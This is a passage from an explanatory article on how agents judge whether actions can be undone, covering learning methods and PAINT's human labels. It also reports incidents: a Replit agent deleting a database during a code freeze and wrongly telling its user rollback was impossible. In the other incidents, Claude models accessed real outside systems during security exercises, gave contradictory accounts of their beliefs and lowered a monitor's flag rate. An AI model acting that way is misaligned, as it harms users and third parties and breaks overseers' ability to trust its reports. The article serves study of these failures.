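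A low score is also weak evidence of what a better policy could do. If the agent always takes each available action with probability at least 0.05, the score would have to be below 0.05³/2, or about 0.00006, to prove that no policy can guarantee a return within three steps. In one experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues blocked actions with scores below 0.2, a threshold supported by the experiments rather than the theorem.

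They used the scores in two ways. One version subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when a step seems hard to reverse, and the other rejects such actions and makes the agent choose again. The results were strong:

- In a pole-balancing task, an agent that received only the penalties, and no reward for balancing, reached the maximum score of 200.
- In a version lasting up to 50,000 steps, an agent that chose at random but had the filter kept the pole up seemingly without limit. Two standard learning methods managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The estimator had trained only on random episodes with an average length of 20 steps.
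- In a grid where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal without stepping on the grass once during training, though it learned more slowly.
- In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the test set and did better than the same agent without it. Some pushes in Sokoban look permanent but are not, and undoing one of them took at least 17 moves.

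In all these tasks, the observations show what the agent needs to know about the state, so the agent can recognise when it has returned to an earlier state because the observation recurs. The experiments do not show how the method works when important parts of the state are hidden.

### When observations and hidden states disagree

A pump with a hidden fault shows how the method can miss permanent damage. Suppose the agent can switch the pump between low and high speed, and a gauge shows only the speed. The first switch to high speed breaks a seal inside the pump, and no action can repair it. If the agent keeps switching, the gauge alternates between "low" and "high". Each reading comes first in about half of the pairs, so the switch gets a score of about 0.5, as if it were perfectly reversible. But the pump never returns to its original state, because the seal is still broken when the gauge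 shows "low" again.

The estimator can also make the opposite error. Suppose the coin in the closed box shows heads at the start of every episode. The agent looks once, then turns the coin twice without looking again, so it observes "heads" and then nothing after each turn. Because "heads" always comes first, the estimator treats the first turn as irreversible. But the second turn restores heads, and the agent knows it, so the first turn has a state return, a known return and a belief return.

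More exploration would correct the second error but not the first. If the agent sometimes looked again after turning the coin twice, it would see heads again, but the gauge would not show the broken seal however often the agent switched.

A clock in the agent's camera view causes an error that exploration cannot correct either. Later images always show later times, so the network can put them in order even if everything else has returned to how it was. Strictly speaking, the state never recurs, because the clock is part of it, but few designers would want to count the passing of time as damage.

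The training task could compare beliefs instead of observations. It would then estimate belief return, and an agent with a correct model would detect its change from believing the seal intact to believing it broken. However, the method would also penalise an agent for looking at a coin it could not shake afterwards. If the network received the agent's full history, it could always identify the later moment, so every action would seem irreversible.

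Later methods still depend on what the agent can recognise. *Learning to Undo* (2025), described earlier, counts actual returns instead of learning temporal order, but it still has to identify the original state. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), Doan, Le and Ta trained a network to give similar codes to observations of unsafe states. Their filter checks an action only if the current observation resembles earlier unsafe ones, so it could not distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one that looked identical. They describe the problem as a POMDP, but their test agents saw the whole grid.

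### Asking a person for help

A robot that knocks an object off a table may keep moving its arm for hours without detecting that it can no longer do its task. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called PAINT for this situation. The agent learns to predict whether it is stuck and asks a person to reset the environment when it predicts that it is. The person also labels some of the states the agent has visited as reversible or irreversible.

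Here "irreversible" means that the agent has no way back to the part of the environment where it started. Once it enters such a state, every later state before the reset is also irreversible. The person can therefore find the first irreversible state by binary search. Labeling the middle state of an episode shows whether the agent was already stuck by then or got stuck later, if at all. In a 500-step episode, the person needs to label only about 9 states to determine the labels of all the others.

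PAINT trains a classifier on the labels, and the agent requests help when the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 0.5. During training, PAINT also gives irreversible states a lower value than any reversible state could have, so the agent learns to avoid them. Before each reset, the agent acts at random for a while to collect more examples of irreversible states.

| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels used | Resets |
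|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | It enters a trench | 3,260 | Automatic, every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug | It drops the mug out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | The peg falls off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | It flips onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that require a label at every step used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed far fewer resets than the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, to which Xie and colleagues added a rule for requesting help. A few thousand human labels therefore worked considerably better than temporal order alone.

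In the maze, a version of PAINT that requested labels only for states where the classifier was uncertain achieved similar success with even fewer labels (under 100).

In the mug task, PAINT succeeded almost every time after a million steps, but only about 60% of the time if it treated all states as reversible until a person labelled them. In the maze, a version that asked about 10 neighbouring states and used the majority answer was still affected by labelling mistakes. It succeeded 60% of the time when 20% of the labels for trench states were wrongly "reversible", and 80% of the time when 20% of the labels for states near the trenches were wrongly "irreversible".

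PAINT tests for a form of state return that only requires the agent to be able to get back to the region where it started, not to one exact state. In most of these tasks, the agent sees its own position and the object's, so it knows which state it is in, though not which states are traps. The running task may be an exception, because Xie and colleagues list speeds among the agent's observations but not the angle of its body, which determines whether it is stuck. The experiments don't measure belief return or separate known return from state return.

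A person who sees only the gauge would label every state reversible, even after the pump's seal has broken. If the person opened the pump and labelled the states correctly, the classifier would still receive the same gauge readings before and after the break. It could learn how often a reading of "low" goes with a broken seal, but it couldn't tell whether the seal was broken in a particular case without some memory of earlier actions.

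Binary search also works only if "irreversible" means that the agent has no chance of getting back. It can fail if the label means that the agent cannot be sure of getting back, because an agent that gets lost might regain that certainty by happening to pass a signpost. A person who labelled only the state after the signpost would wrongly conclude that the agent had been sure of getting back all along.

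## Reports of AI agents misjudging what could be undone

In the learning experiments, researchers controlled the environment and could check whether an agent could still return to an earlier state. Agents built on language models now change real databases, files and accounts, often without knowing what backups exist or who owns a system. In two documented cases, agents got such facts wrong in opposite directions. In the first, an agent described a loss as permanent although its user could reverse it. In the second, models treated real systems as parts of a simulation. The sources report what the agents did and wrote, and the explanation below, which uses hidden states and beliefs, is an interpretation.

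### A deletion that the user could reverse

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, but the agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin then asked about recovery. In a post quoted by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and said it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin did it manually, while an interview-based article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

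The hidden variable was whether a usable earlier version of the database still existed. The agent's answer implied a probability of 0, but one did exist. Lemkin could also inspect the restored data, so he had something close to a known return.

An agent that is unsure whether a backup exists can often find out by trying to restore it. If a failed attempt takes an hour and rebuilding the data would take 100 hours, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 1%. But if the agent is wrongly certain that no backup exists, it has no reason to try, and a recoverable loss can become permanent if the user believes it. Others did at first accept that the deletion was permanent. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse it and quoted Lemkin as saying "No ability to rollback".

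The agent's beliefs are less clear. According to Fortune, Lemkin suspected that it had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Only the second would involve a false belief. The agent might also have produced a plausible answer without assessing the options. According to Tom's Hardware, it later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but an explanation written on request afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. Its reported statements about recovery also came after the deletion, so they do not show whether it had considered recovery before it acted.

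Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures limit the damage from an agent's mistakes even if it misjudges what can be undone.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The second case comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model was attempting a security exercise to find a secret on a fictional target. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it able to reach the real internet.

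Anthropic analyses the incidents as biased reasoning and recklessness, not as mistakes about reversibility. But whether the models' actions could be undone depended on the same hidden facts. Operators can undo everything that happened in a simulation by discarding it, but they cannot do this with another organisation's computers.

| Model | Hidden fact | What the model's statements suggested | Consequence outside the exercise |
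|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Whether the internet it reached was real | It was simulated | Fifteen outside machines installed its malicious software package |
| Internal research model | Whether the internet and nearby machines were real | They were part of a replica built for the exercise | It downloaded files from unrelated organisations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whether a real company had agreed to take part | It probably had | It downloaded user data and deleted a user account |
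| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the machines it found belonged to the exercise | They did | It read an outsider's personal information |

Some of these consequences may have been partly reversible. A public repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and a company may be able to restore a deleted account from a backup. But removing the package did not remove copies already installed elsewhere, and once someone's personal information has been read, a backup cannot undo that. According to Anthropic, the research model's reasoning described one step involving exposed cloud infrastructure as harmless and reversible.

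Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. The research model investigated the question more carefully, but it also recognised less of the evidence in context (31%) than its copies did when they saw each piece separately (66%).

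An ideal agent would not remain so confident. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in the simulation. After seven independent observations, its probability that the internet is real rises from 1% to 56%.

This calculation fails if the alternative is a perfect replica. A perfect replica produces every observation with the same probability as the real internet, so observations cannot change the agent's belief. The research model moved towards this hypothesis when it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. An agent in that position needs outside information, such as an operator's answer, or must choose actions that are acceptable whether the internet is real or a replica.

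Even a small chance that Mythos 5's target was real could justify stopping. At one point, Anthropic asked the model for that probability, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite the risk, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. A shield based on belief supports would block a permanently harmful action under either estimate.

### Stated beliefs and formal beliefs

The incidents also show how hard it is to infer a model's beliefs from what it writes. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

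Mythos 5 did not answer as if it were reporting a single belief in the formal sense. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question included a promise that its answer would be private. It also gave contradictory answers, so Anthropic concluded that at least one could not be an honest report of its beliefs.

The model's actions did not reveal a clear belief either. Researchers added evidence that the internet was real when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

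Opus 4.7's behavior depended on a different hidden fact, whether it was allowed to access the company's system. It already accepted that the company was real, and further evidence of this barely changed how often it engaged the system. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to 0%. A mistaken belief in a simulation therefore does not explain all four incidents.

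During long tasks, software compacts a model's context, replacing the earlier record with a shorter one. Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that it might affect real systems after the first compaction, but did so about 40% of the time after the second. Anthropic reports these shifts without establishing their cause, but they show that a model's stated view can change sharply when its record of the past changes.

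*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work, treats an agent's knowledge as always reversible because software can delete the latest part of the agent's context. This does not contradict the earlier proofs that an agent cannot give up certain information, because those proofs assume that it remembers everything. But deleting part of the context also deletes the record of the agent's actions. If the outside world is not restored too, the agent returns to its old view of a world that has since changed. The guarantee that an almost sure return to an earlier belief rules out permanent damage then no longer applies, because the restored belief ignores part of what happened. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback covers both database changes and the AI's conversation, which avoids this mismatch for everything the rollback includes.

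A model's mistaken account can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which claimed that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. In the Replit case, the agent's false statement reached its user and the press.

These cases show that an agent's account of what can be recovered can differ in practice from what actually can be, but they do not show how often. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, comprising seven runs. These figures do not give an error rate, because many of the transcripts involved no real outside system for the model to misjudge. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's caution in July that the first three incidents were isolated and not part of a controlled comparison.

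Reports of cases like Replit's are also selective. A false claim that something is irreversible is discovered only if somebody tries to reverse it anyway. If users usually accept such claims, most of these errors will go unnoticed.

Anthropic also tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. The results therefore measure what models do when they think an environment is fake, but not how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

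### Measuring judgement and recovery

Direct measurements of how well models judge reversibility are scarce, and the clearest one is old. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) tested five models on 1,439 recordings of smartphone actions. The models had to identify, for example, whether a user could undo an action in one step, only within a time limit, or only with outside help. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompt. The models included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

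The correct answers were uncertain too. The first two human annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements. The low agreement is understandable if reversibility depends on facts that a recording does not show.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) demonstrates this dependence with a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft. Reopening the closed tab restored text in an ordinary text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer kind of editor was lost in all three. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab cannot tell whether it can recover the draft. Waghmare and Sufi also found that successfully restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

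A better task score does not show that a system can tell reversible actions from irreversible ones. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that blocks an agent's action unless the filter finds an adequate way to undo it. The filter improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. In one of these, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, similar to the full filter's gain of 0.080 in a separate run.

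More recently, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what agents do when the relevant fact is hidden. They asked agents to perform irreversible tasks, such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named person. In some runs, two reservations matched the name. An agent's evidence, as Zhao and colleagues define it, is a belief support. In the first row of the table, only one record matched. The other rows show how often agents acted without first establishing which record the user meant.

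| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a total count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, opened the second record whenever the count revealed it, but they had no reason to stop when nothing revealed it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same with one record as with two, it must act before asking a question equally often in both cases. Better reasoning cannot remove this limit, so the agent needs a more informative search or, as in the earlier experiments with learning agents, a person's help.

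Zhao and colleagues also made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents and provided a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back now acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs. A restore tool makes it possible to return to the earlier state, but nobody will use it if the agent cancels the wrong person's flight and the user does not find out.

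Recognising that recovery is possible and carrying it out are separate skills. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reported that researchers often design rollback mechanisms but almost never measure whether agents can recover. Bang, Park and colleagues have since tested recovery in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), using agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They model the task as a POMDP because a hidden configuration file can change without affecting the screenshot.

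Their test moves an agent away from a state on a successful path, then lets it try to return. A return counts only if the screen matches and the remaining actions from the original path still complete the task. This check can detect hidden changes that comparing screenshots would miss, but it could still miss damage that does not affect the rest of the task.

Agents rarely restored the earlier state when they just continued working, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when they were explicitly told to recover it. Bang and colleagues also had to give the instructed agents information about the hidden part of that state, because the earlier screenshot alone did not determine which state to restore.
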